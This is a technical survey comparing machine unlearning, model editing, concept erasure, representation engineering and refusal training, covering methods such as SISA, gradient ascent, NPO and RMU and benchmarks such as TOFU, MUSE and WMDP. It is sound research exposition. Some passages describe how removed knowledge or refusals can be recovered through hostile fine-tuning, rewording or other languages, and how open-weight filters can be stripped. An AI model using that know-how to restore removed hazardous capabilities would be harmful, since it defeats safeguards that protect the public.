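# Five research communities and one problem: unlearning, model editing, concept erasure, representation engineering and refusal training

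## What it means to remove something from a trained model

Machine unlearning, model editing, concept erasure, representation engineering and refusal training are five areas of artificial intelligence research on how to change a trained model so that it no longer knows, says or does a particular thing. That thing can be a private person's address, a copyrighted book, an outdated fact, a living painter's style or the steps for making a nerve agent. Most of the work concerns language models, which produce text, and image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Researchers in the five areas disagree, often without noticing, about what counts as success, how to test for it, and who might try to restore what was removed.

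Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have a company delete their data, and *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the first research on unlearning mainly to that right. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but once it has trained a model on the data, nobody knows exactly where in the model the data are. Liu distinguishes removing data at the owner's request, where the owner may want proof that the data are gone, from correcting a model that has learned something toxic, outdated or dangerous. A developer correcting a model can accept weaker guarantees, because people are willing to use models that are just safe enough.

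### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The output depends on the model's *weights*, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. Large models have billions of them. In *pretraining*, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a far smaller and more selective collection, such as a few thousand good answers to questions. It takes much less computation than pretraining, and it can add or remove a behavior.

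*Activations* are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output, and they differ for every input. In the usual design, the model has many layers and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, which every layer adds to. These vectors hold much of the information the model is using at that moment. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", an early GPT model from OpenAI continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, disrupted such answers by adding noise to the vectors for the subject's name, then found places in the middle layers where restoring the original activations could bring back the right answer.

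A developer cannot simply delete a document from a trained model, because no individual weight holds it. Each training step changes a great many weights slightly, and millions of documents have affected every weight. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but retraining a large model is expensive. Liu points out that finding the text is also laborious, as when a developer must find every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens.

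How a developer releases a model determines who can access its weights and activations. With a *hosted* model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send and receive text. The developer can filter that text in both directions, watch for abuse, and replace the model with a repaired one. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model. Users can then read and alter its activations, fine-tune it on whatever they like, and remove any filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) rates open-weight models as having a larger attack surface (more ways to tamper with or misuse them) than closed models, and the methods for defending them as less well studied.

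Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models for general use) in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, from the OECD. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary models.

### The form that the five problems share

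Call the trained model M. The *target* is whatever someone wants out of it: the influence of certain data, a fact, a concept, a capability or a behaviour. The task is to produce a second model, M′, that meets two conditions:

1. M′ lacks the target.
2. In every other respect M′ is the same as M.

In some methods, the changed model M′ keeps the old weights and adds code that adjusts the activations as the model runs.

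Condition 2 is necessary because a model with random weights would satisfy condition 1 for any target. Researchers call M′'s performance on everything else its *utility*. They usually specify both conditions with examples, with a *forget set* representing the target and a *retain set* representing what should stay the same.

Examples do not settle where the target ends, though. Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden includes unlearning the colour of his cat. Image generators raise the same problem. According to *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), a generator that has lost the concept "cat" should ideally still draw a lion properly. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether a model that has to forget "Paris is the capital of France" should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Somebody has to decide where these limits lie, and for many targets the training data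 do not help.

### Forty documents about a novelist

The following invented example applies to all five areas. A developer trains M on a huge collection of text that includes 40 documents about an invented novelist. No other text mentions her, so anything M gets right about her, apart from lucky guesses, comes from those documents. Thirty of them give Trieste as her birthplace. Only one, an interview, mentions a second novel, which she burned. The owner of 3 of the documents then withdraws them. Two are reviews that repeat information from the other documents, including her birthplace, and the third is the interview.

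For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They fine-tuned models on the profiles, then tested whether unlearning methods could make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were invented, the researchers knew the only source of every fact and could train a comparison model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. TOFU's forget sets include everything the model saw about an author, whereas in the novelist's case 37 documents remain, and most of the difficulty comes from them.

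### Compared with what, by what test, against whom

A developer can produce something like M′ without changing any weights, by instructing the model to pretend that it has never heard of the novelist. Liu notes that capable models are good at this. Whether such an instruction counts as removal depends on three questions, which the five areas answer differently.

**Which reference is removal measured against?** The owner of the 3 documents might reasonably ask for the *retrained reference*, the model that would result from training from scratch without the forget set. That model would still name Trieste, because 28 other documents do. It would have no source for the burned novel, but it might well make up an answer if asked about her second book. Yoon and colleagues accept such inventions as an expected result of removing evidence. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou,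 Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a collection of shapes, from which the forget set is two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still handles the two circles correctly, because it has other circles to learn from, but it gets the star wrong.

A developer who wants to remove the novelist altogether needs to compare M′ with a model that never trained on any of the 40 documents. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of the specified examples and reserving "unlearning" for removing everything the examples represent. This report calls the first *data deletion* and the second *capability unlearning*, which covers removing a whole body of knowledge as well as an ability. Researchers in other areas don't use either kind of retrained model, and instead compare M′ with a new answer that someone has chosen or a policy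 about which questions the model should decline.

**Which test is used?** The simplest test is to ask M′ where the novelist comes from and see whether the answer contains "Trieste". More careful tests reword the question, compare the probability that M′ gives to the true answer with the probabilities of false ones, or look for the information in the activations. A *recovery test* goes further and tries to bring the target back with new prompts, changed activations or further training. The choice of test can change whether the removal counts as a success. According to Yoon and colleagues, recent work on language models most often counts a removal as successful when the model fails to produce the expected answer. An M′ that declines every question about the novelist would pass that test, but it would be a poor copy of the retrained reference, which readily answers questions about Trieste.

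A *threat model* specifies who might look for the target and what access they have: prompts only, fine-tuning through a service, or the weights themselves. An M′ that resists someone who can only prompt it may fail within hours against someone who has the weights. *The Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that even the leading tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. This is why it matters whether a method achieves *removal* or only *suppression*, which hides the target but leaves it easy to recover. Some adversaries already have the information. The owner of the interview, for example, wants to find out whether the developer's model still contains traces of it.

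### What the five communities would do

An *unlearning* researcher would try to delete the influence of the 3 documents, removing the burned novel but keeping Trieste. If the request covered everything about the novelist, the researcher would treat the 3 documents as a sample and try to remove what M learned from all 40. A *model editing* researcher would change the answer to one question, so that M′ gives her birthplace as Lisbon however the user words it, and would leave other writers' birthplaces alone. A *concept erasure* researcher would try to make the topic unreadable from the activations or, in an image generator, to stop the model from drawing her. A *representation engineering* researcher would look for the pattern of activations associated with the novelist and steer the model away from it while it runs. A *refusal training* researcher would fine-tune M on questions about her,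 each paired with a polite answer that declines to discuss the subject.

Only data deletion aims to meet the request that the owner made. The other approaches meet requests that developers also receive, and they differ in ways that their shared form hides. Model editing, for instance, starts from a predefined piece of knowledge that the model should end up with, whereas unlearning doesn't have to replace what it removes, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Meng and colleagues therefore check whether the edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does when the prompt is paraphrased, and whether it still gets an unrelated fact right.

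The guarantee in concept erasure is narrower but, within its limits, exact. *LEACE* (2023) presents a formula that provably prevents every linear classifier (a predictor that can only take weighted sums of the activations) from detecting the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. For image generators, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) instead lists measures of how often the erasure succeeds, how realistic the pictures remain, and how well they match their descriptions.

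Representation engineering has the widest range of targets. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as identifying how the model represents a concept, then using that knowledge to control the output. The concept may be honesty, a personality trait or a task, and the aim is to strengthen it as often as to weaken it. Refusal training, by contrast, requires only that M′ decline to give the facts about the novelist, whether or not it still contains them.

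The table shows the usual practice in each community, though individual papers depart from it. Unlearning has two rows because data deletion and capability unlearning use different references.

| Community | Target | Reference | Usual test | Assumed adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning: data deletion | The influence of specified training examples | The retrained reference | Statistical comparison with the retrained reference; attempts to tell whether an example was in the training data | Someone looking for traces of the deleted data |
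| Unlearning: capability unlearning | A body of knowledge or an ability | In principle, a model that never trained on any of it; in practice, often none | Accuracy on questions about the subject | Someone who wants the knowledge, through prompts or fine-tuning |
| Model editing | One chosen fact | The new answer that the editor specifies | The new answer to the question and its paraphrases; unchanged answers elsewhere | Usually none |
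| Concept erasure | A concept, in activations or in pictures | For activations, a predictor that ignores them; for pictures, the original generator minus the concept | Accuracy of a classifier on the activations; how often the concept still appears in pictures, and their quality | A chosen class of classifier; a user who writes prompts |
| Representation engineering | A concept or behaviour, to weaken or strengthen | The same model without steering | Change in the behaviour; general ability | Usually none, since the operator runs the model |
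| Refusal training | Answers to certain requests | The developer's policy | Share of those requests that the model declines | A user who rewords the request |

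## Machine unlearning as the deletion of training data

Research on machine unlearning began with requests like the one from the owner of the 3 documents. By October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under a ruling on the "right to be forgotten" by the European Union's highest court. A search engine can remove a link from its index, but it may also have computed other things from the same data. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang described a member of their laboratory who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the television show "Jeopardy!", and the laptop owner's phone kept sending him news about the show after he deleted the search from his history.

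Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" for reversing the effect of deleted data on a trained model. They wanted unlearning to be complete and quick, and achieved both for some simple models. For example, a spam filter may rely only on counts of how many spam and ordinary messages contain each word. To forget one message, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the filter. Cao and Yang rewrote several learning algorithms so that they depended on the data only through a few such sums. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining without one bad sample took over a day, while subtraction took less than a second.

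Neural networks don't have such sums. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a document that comes early in training affects what the model learns from every later one. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Unlearning* that with this kind of training, the subtraction method's error can be arbitrarily large unless the training is very short.

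### The retrained model as the reference

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. The Biobank was informing researchers that some participants had withdrawn, but researchers had already trained thousands of models on the records. Ginart and colleagues count data as deleted when the model looks as if the developer had trained it only on the remaining participants' records.

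Retraining from scratch always meets this definition, which makes it a convenient reference. The only open question is whether a faster method can produce the same result. For *k*-means, a simple method of sorting data into groups, Ginart and colleagues found algorithms that handled deletions over 100 times faster than retraining on average. One of them rounds the centre of each group to a point on a grid. Removing a single record usually leaves the rounded centres unchanged, and the algorithm can check whether they have moved.

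The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. Ginart and colleagues therefore compare distributions, and require each possible model to be as likely to come out of the deletion procedure as out of retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data can have different weights, and that different datasets can produce the same weights, so examining a single model cannot establish whether data was deleted.

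The definition does not guarantee privacy either. Ginart and colleagues observe that a program that prints its entire dataset could support perfect deletion, since it could drop one record and print the rest.

### A definition that allows small differences

Exact equality is hard to achieve cheaply. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, worked with a looser version that borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. In its simplest form, a deletion procedure is (ε, δ)-unlearning if these two inequalities hold for every training set D, every forget set F within it, and every set of models R:

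Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

- **A** is the training procedure. A(D) is the original model, and A(D∖F) is the retrained reference.
- **U** is the deletion procedure, which takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and returns the changed model.
- **R** is any collection of possible models, such as all those that name Trieste as the novelist's birthplace. Because the inequalities must hold for every R, no property of the model can reveal much about which procedure produced it.
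- **ε** limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 the factor e^ε is 1.
- **δ** is a small extra allowance for rare outcomes. If retraining never produces a model in R, the deletion procedure may still do so with probability up to δ.

Suppose retraining lands in R with probability 0.20, and that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the deletion procedure must land in R with probability between 0.20 ÷ 1.105 and 0.20 × 1.105, or 0.181 and 0.221. With δ = 0.01, the range widens to between 0.172 and 0.231. If a coin toss decides which of the two kinds of model an auditor receives, the auditor can identify it correctly at most 52.5% of the time when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. At ε = 5, the deletion procedure's probability of landing in R can be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.995, which is a very weak guarantee. Liu asks who should decide what values are good enough, a question that can't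 be settled mathematically.

Neel and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for *convex* models, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest possible error. After a deletion, their algorithm takes a few more training steps on the remaining data, which brings the model within a known distance of the best one for those data. It then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining gap. In some of their algorithms, only the published model meets the definition, and the developer keeps a secret internal copy that still carries traces of the deleted data. Large neural networks are not convex, so this distance is not known and the proof does not apply to them.

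### Exact deletion by sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues took a different route, which works for neural networks because it changes how the developer trains them in the first place. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into *shards*, with each example in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let nothing pass between the models.
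3. Within each shard, add the data in *slices*. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then add the second slice, continue training and save again, until the shard is complete.
4. To make a prediction, run all the models and combine their outputs, for example by majority vote.
5. When a deletion request arrives, find the shard and slice that hold the example. Go back to the weights saved just before that slice and retrain that one model from there, without the example.

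No trace of the deleted example survives, because the developer keeps only weights that were trained without it. Liu therefore writes that "the algorithm is the proof" of deletion.

With *s* shards of *r* slices each, handling a single deletion request can be up to (*r* + 1) × *s* ÷ 2 times faster than full retraining. This is 510 times faster for the 20 shards and 50 slices that Bourtoule and colleagues used. Their measured speed-ups were far smaller because there were multiple requests, which fell in different shards. Eight requests that fall at random among 20 shards affect nearly seven of them on average. The speed-up was 4.63 times for eight requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and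 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced the drop to about 2 points.

The ImageNet result shows why SISA has not solved the problem for language models. Each model in the ensemble learns from a fraction of the data, whereas large language models get much of their ability from training one big model on all of it. Liu thinks recent work on merging models might make sharding worth revisiting.

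Exact deletion can also leak information. Neel and colleagues cite attacks on SISA in which someone who sees the model before and after a deletion can compare the two and work out whose data was removed. The definition doesn't rule this out because it covers only the model that remains after the deletion.

### What approximate methods give up

Most methods for large models start from the finished model and train it a little more. *Gradient ascent* runs training in reverse on the forget set, so each step makes that text less probable. Other methods combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, to limit the damage. These methods take far less compute than retraining, but they don't prove that the data's influence has been removed. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, note that the ε and δ of approximate methods are generally unknown.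 A developer who has run gradient ascent on the 3 documents cannot show that ε is 0.1 rather than 10.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. A model that never trained on the interview would assign it about the same probability as any other interview it had not seen, but gradient ascent can push the probability below that level because it keeps lowering it until the developer stops the process.

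*Membership inference* can detect both kinds of error. It estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from the model's *loss*, which measures how improbable the text is according to the model. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text. To test a deletion, researchers compare the forget set with similar texts that were not in the training data. If the forget set still has a lower loss, the method has removed too little (under-unlearning). If its loss is abnormally high, the method has over-unlearned, which also reveals the deletion.

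In 2023 a public contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, used the same idea to score entries. Kaggle hosted it from September to November, and it drew 1,121 teams and 1,923 entries. Teams were given a model that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces, and had to delete the data of some of those people (the forget set) in at most about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. According to Liu, the organisers compared 512 models from each deletion method with 512 retrained ones. For each photograph in the forget set, they tried many simple rules for telling the two groups of models apart by their outputs, and kept the most successful rule.

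The estimate of ε is the larger of log((1 − δ − FPR) ÷ FNR) and log((1 − δ − FNR) ÷ FPR), where FPR and FNR are the shares of the two groups that the rule misclassifies. A rule with error rates of 10% and 20% gives an ε of about 2.1 when δ = 0. A better rule might have given a larger value, so a low estimate is weaker evidence than a proof. The organisers combined the estimates for all the photographs and then lowered the score of any method that had made the model less accurate.

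Liu reports scores of about 0.19 for retraining, 0.12 for the winner and 0.06 for plain gradient ascent. Many of the best entries added noise to the weights or reset some of them, then trained on the retain set to repair the damage. These entries made real progress, but on one small model and one kind of request. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) later tested 23 deletion methods on image classifiers in six scenarios, such as forgetting a whole class of images or only the examples the model knew best. Contest winners did well in some scenarios and badly in others.

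### Tests for language models

Training hundreds of copies of a large language model is out of the question, so Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to need only one reference model, which never saw the fictitious authors to be forgotten. To compare it with the unlearned model they use the *truth ratio*:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

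The truth ratio divides the average probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded right answer, with both corrected for answer length. The right answer is reworded because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on. For example, one question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. If a model gives the right answer a corrected probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones an average of 0.12, the ratio is 0.2, and the model has evidently learned something about her. A model that was never trained on text about her might give both about 0.25, for a ratio near 1.

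Each model gets one truth ratio for every question in the forget set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions and returns a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this *p*-value the *forget quality*. Before any unlearning, a model trained on all the authors scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ with a tenth of the authors in the forget set. None of the four methods they tried scored above the usual threshold of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. Some did on larger sets, but by then the models were useless, and one answered a question about an author's plans with "running running running".

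Forget quality is a looser standard than (ε, δ). It compares one unlearned model with one reference model across many questions, whereas the (ε, δ) definition covers every model that either procedure could have produced. A high *p*-value shows only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with the 40 questions about two authors than with the 400 about twenty. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also changes significantly depending on whether the test uses the original or the reworded answers.

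In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) moved to real text by fine-tuning models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. They tested eight deletion methods against six criteria, three covering what a data owner would want and three that matter to the company that runs the model.

| Criterion | How MUSE measures it |
|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | Give the model the start of a passage and compare its continuation with the original |
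| No knowledge memorisation | Compare its answers to questions about the forget set with the right ones |
| No privacy leakage | Run membership inference and compare the result with that for the retrained reference |
| Utility | Ask questions about the retain set |
| Scalability | See how the results change as the forget set grows |
| Sustainability | See how they change after several requests in a row |

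The retrained reference model scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about the deleted news articles and 28.9 on questions about the Harry Potter books, though it had trained on neither. The scores measure overlap in wording, so a sensible guess earns some points, and a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia stayed in the training data. A perfect deletion should therefore score about 30. Plain gradient ascent scored 0 on both collections, and it also scored 0 on the questions that the model should still have been able to answer.

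Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set looked much better on the news articles, with a score of 31.0 on the deleted material that nearly matched the reference. But its privacy leakage was 108.1, where 0 is ideal and large positive numbers mean over-unlearning, and the model had lost half its utility. Membership inference could have easily identified the deleted articles, even though asking the model questions about them would have suggested that unlearning had worked. Lee and colleagues also found that utility fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and again with each of four successive requests. This matters because the law gives companies a deadline for each request, so they can't save them all up for the next retraining.

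### Who is looking for a trace

In this work's threat model, a data subject or an auditor wants to know whether the data left a trace. Bourtoule and colleagues describe an honest company that must convince a user that it has erased their data. Someone trying to restore a dangerous ability is a different adversary, and membership inference is weak evidence of whether that person will succeed, because a model can show no sign of having trained on particular documents and still have learned the subject from others.

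Liu describes work on *forging*, which shows that two different datasets can lead to the same model. For example, removing one point from a perfectly straight line of points doesn't change the line that best fits them. An auditor may therefore be unable to prove from the weights alone that a deletion took place, and has to inspect the process or trust the company.

The standard tests can also miss traces of deleted data. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, altered deleted images by amounts too small to see. Some unlearned models still recognised the altered images when a retrained model did not. On CIFAR-10, a common dataset of small pictures, this happened with over 7% of the deleted images. Hsu and colleagues also prove that an (ε, δ) guarantee does not rule out such disagreements unless the match with retraining is exact.

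### What deletion leaves in place

The retrained reference for the novelist is still trained on the other 37 documents. Suppose that models trained on all 40 documents name Trieste 96% of the time, and models trained without the 3 withdrawn documents do so 95% of the time. A perfect deletion would then lower the rate by only one percentage point.

If M learned about the burned novel, deletion should remove that knowledge. But M may have been trained only once on the interview, the sole source for the novel, and retained nothing, in which case a perfect deletion might not change any of its answers about the novelist. Triantafillou and colleagues, in the 2026 paper that proposed the word "untraining", say that when a model has not memorised the examples in the forget set, the right solution is to leave the model alone. A developer could therefore be correct to do nothing, though this would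 be hard to explain to the owner.

People outside the field often expect more from unlearning. Someone who asks a company to make its model forget them probably wants it to forget whatever it learned about them, not only what it learned from certain files. This approach leaves in place anything the model also learned from other data, and none of the tests above would count that as a fault.

Researchers who work on data deletion can reply that they never promised to remove knowledge that other documents also contain. The owner of 3 documents has no claim over what the other 37 contain. Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this narrower task, add that the standard can also require more than preventing the model from revealing what the deleted text said. If a developer trained a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission,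 the model must lose any general skill it gained from them, unless retraining without them would have produced the same skill. Maini and colleagues expect most requests to come from people who appear in very few documents, such as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. If nothing else in the training data mentions that person, deleting the article's influence also removes the model's knowledge of them.

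## Unlearning as the removal of knowledge and capabilities

Unlike a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article, Harry Potter is the subject of summaries, reviews and quizzes across the web, so a model that never trained on the seven novels would still learn a good deal about Hogwarts. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) nevertheless targeted the novels in one of the first unlearning experiments on a large language model.

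Eldan and Russinovich described their goal in the terms of data deletion, as approximating retraining without the target text. But they were working with Meta's Llama 2 and had no access to its training data, so they built their own forget set from the Harry Potter novels (2.1 million tokens) and synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries (1 million tokens). Retraining was infeasible because pretraining had taken Meta over 184,000 GPU-hours.

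### Forgetting Harry Potter

Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, did not give Eldan and Russinovich promising results, and they give two reasons. When Harry introduces himself in the novels, the word after "My name is" is "Harry". Making that word less probable mostly damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". And in a sentence that names Harry's best friends, making "Ron" less probable just moves the probability to "Hermione". They needed a plausible alternative for every token, namely the one that a model without the novels would have predicted. They estimated it like this:

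1. Train a copy of the model further on the forget set. This *reinforced* copy favours Harry Potter words even more than the original does.
2. Have GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the novels, with a generic replacement for each. "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball", and "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy". The list had about 1,500 entries.
3. Run the original model on the text with the replacements, and record the score it gives each possible next token.
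4. Lower the score of any token that the reinforced copy scores higher: new score = original score − 5 × (reinforced score − original score).
5. Fine-tune the original model to predict the token with the highest new score when it sees the unaltered text.

If "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced copy, its new score is 0. A token that scores 9 in both keeps that score and becomes the training target.

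The fine-tuning took about one hour of processor time. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, and the model continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball". Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's familiarity with the novels on 300 prompts, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on each of seven general benchmarks fell by less than 3 percentage points.

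A score near zero is good if the aim is a model that knows nothing about Harry Potter, but retraining without the novels would not produce such a score. The model still named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools, though it attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series. Eldan and Russinovich count such answers as leaks and describe them as Wikipedia-level knowledge. If the goal is data deletion, these answers are not leaks, because a model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would have that knowledge. Yet Eldan and Russinovich also warn that the method may have the unwanted side effect of making the model forget Wikipedia's article about the books. The experiment's goal is data deletion, but its test measures the removal of a subject, which is a different task.

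Later researchers have looked for a substitute reference. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses ICLM-7B, a separate model whose pretraining did not include the novels. This is better than no reference, but separately built models differ in many other ways. The forgetting was also shallow. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the unlearned model readily gave facts about Harry Potter when asked in Russian.

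### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

Unlearning can also target dangerous knowledge, where no one has asked for particular documents to be removed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to stop models from helping people build biological, chemical and cyber weapons. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-choice questions, 4,157 in one version, that cost over $200,000 to write. Publishing questions about the most dangerous information would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components. For instance, the benchmark includes expert-level virology but not introductory biology.

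An unlearning method should reduce accuracy on the WMDP questions to 25%, the level of random guessing, without lowering scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The method can't use the WMDP questions for training. Its forget set consists of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for biology, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. It has to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge based on these samples. Li and colleagues did not try unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

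Neither condition for data deletion holds here. The models came from other developers, so the forget set may include papers that a model never trained on and must be missing many relevant papers that it did train on. There is also no retrained model to use as a reference for the right score. A model trained on ordinary biology but none of the hazardous papers might rule out some wrong answers and score above 25%, just as the retrained models in MUSE scored about 30 on material that was not in their training data.

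### Three loss functions

A *loss function* turns a model's behaviour into a number that training lowers. Below, p is the probability that the model currently gives to a text in the forget set, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it.

**Gradient ascent** uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

loss = average of log p over the forget set

Lowering this number means lowering p, and the number has no lower limit. The logarithm is −0.7 when p is 0.5 and −6.9 when p is 0.001, and it keeps falling as p approaches zero. The problem is worse because, in a simple classifier, the strength of each step is proportional to 1 − p. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowly, with a strength of 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the text, and is almost at full strength (0.999) when p has fallen to 0.001 and training should stop.

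Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of unlearning by gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. On the TOFU task of forgetting 1% of the invented authors, gradient ascent matched the retrained reference model most closely at the sixth step, then deteriorated drastically. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

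**Negative preference optimization**, or NPO, adapts a method for training models on pairs of answers in which people prefer one to the other. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget set as a list of rejected ones:

loss = (2 ÷ β) × average of log(1 + (p ÷ p₀)^β) over the forget set

This loss can't fall below zero, and each example's push fades as the model forgets it. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the push by

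weight = 2p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. Once p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, the weight is about 0.02 if β is 1 and 0.77 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a simple model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

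On TOFU, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that could forget 10% of the authors with a forget quality above 0.05 and keep most of the model's utility. With retuned settings, it could forget 90% of them. Training on the retain set improved both forgetting and utility, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as the retrained reference model does.

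**RMU**, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on activations. Li and colleagues first described a version called CUT. It computed the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. RMU uses a random direction instead. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

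loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

- **h(x)** is the vector of activations that the model computes for text x at one chosen layer, and **h₀(x)** is the original model's vector at the same layer.
- **u** is a random vector of length 1, which stays fixed throughout the training.
- **c** sets how long the target vector is. Dang and colleagues used 6.5.
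- **α** sets how much the retain set counts. They used 1,200.

The double bars denote the distance between two vectors. The first term moves the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

### Why a random vector works

If the training succeeds, layer 7 produces nearly the same vector for every hazardous text. Later layers then receive almost no information about what the user asked, so their output can barely depend on it. Dang and colleagues predicted that the model would become less confident in its answers, and tested this on 3,260 WMDP questions. For each of the first 30 tokens of an answer, they recorded the highest score the model gave any possible token. After RMU, these scores were lower and more tightly clustered.

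The target's length, c, matters because activations grow longer in later layers. With c at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 onwards, where the activations were already longer than the target and barely moved. A larger c lowered WMDP accuracy further but also damaged general knowledge. Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length for each text and works at most layers.

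The table gives Dang and colleagues' figures for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. LLMU, the comparison method, combines gradient ascent with other losses.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

These numbers are impressive if the aim is to make the model useless on a subject, but they don't show that it resembles a model that never learned the subject. A model that had never learned virology would answer a virology question fluently but incorrectly, whereas Li and colleagues' unlearned model produced gibberish when they attacked it.

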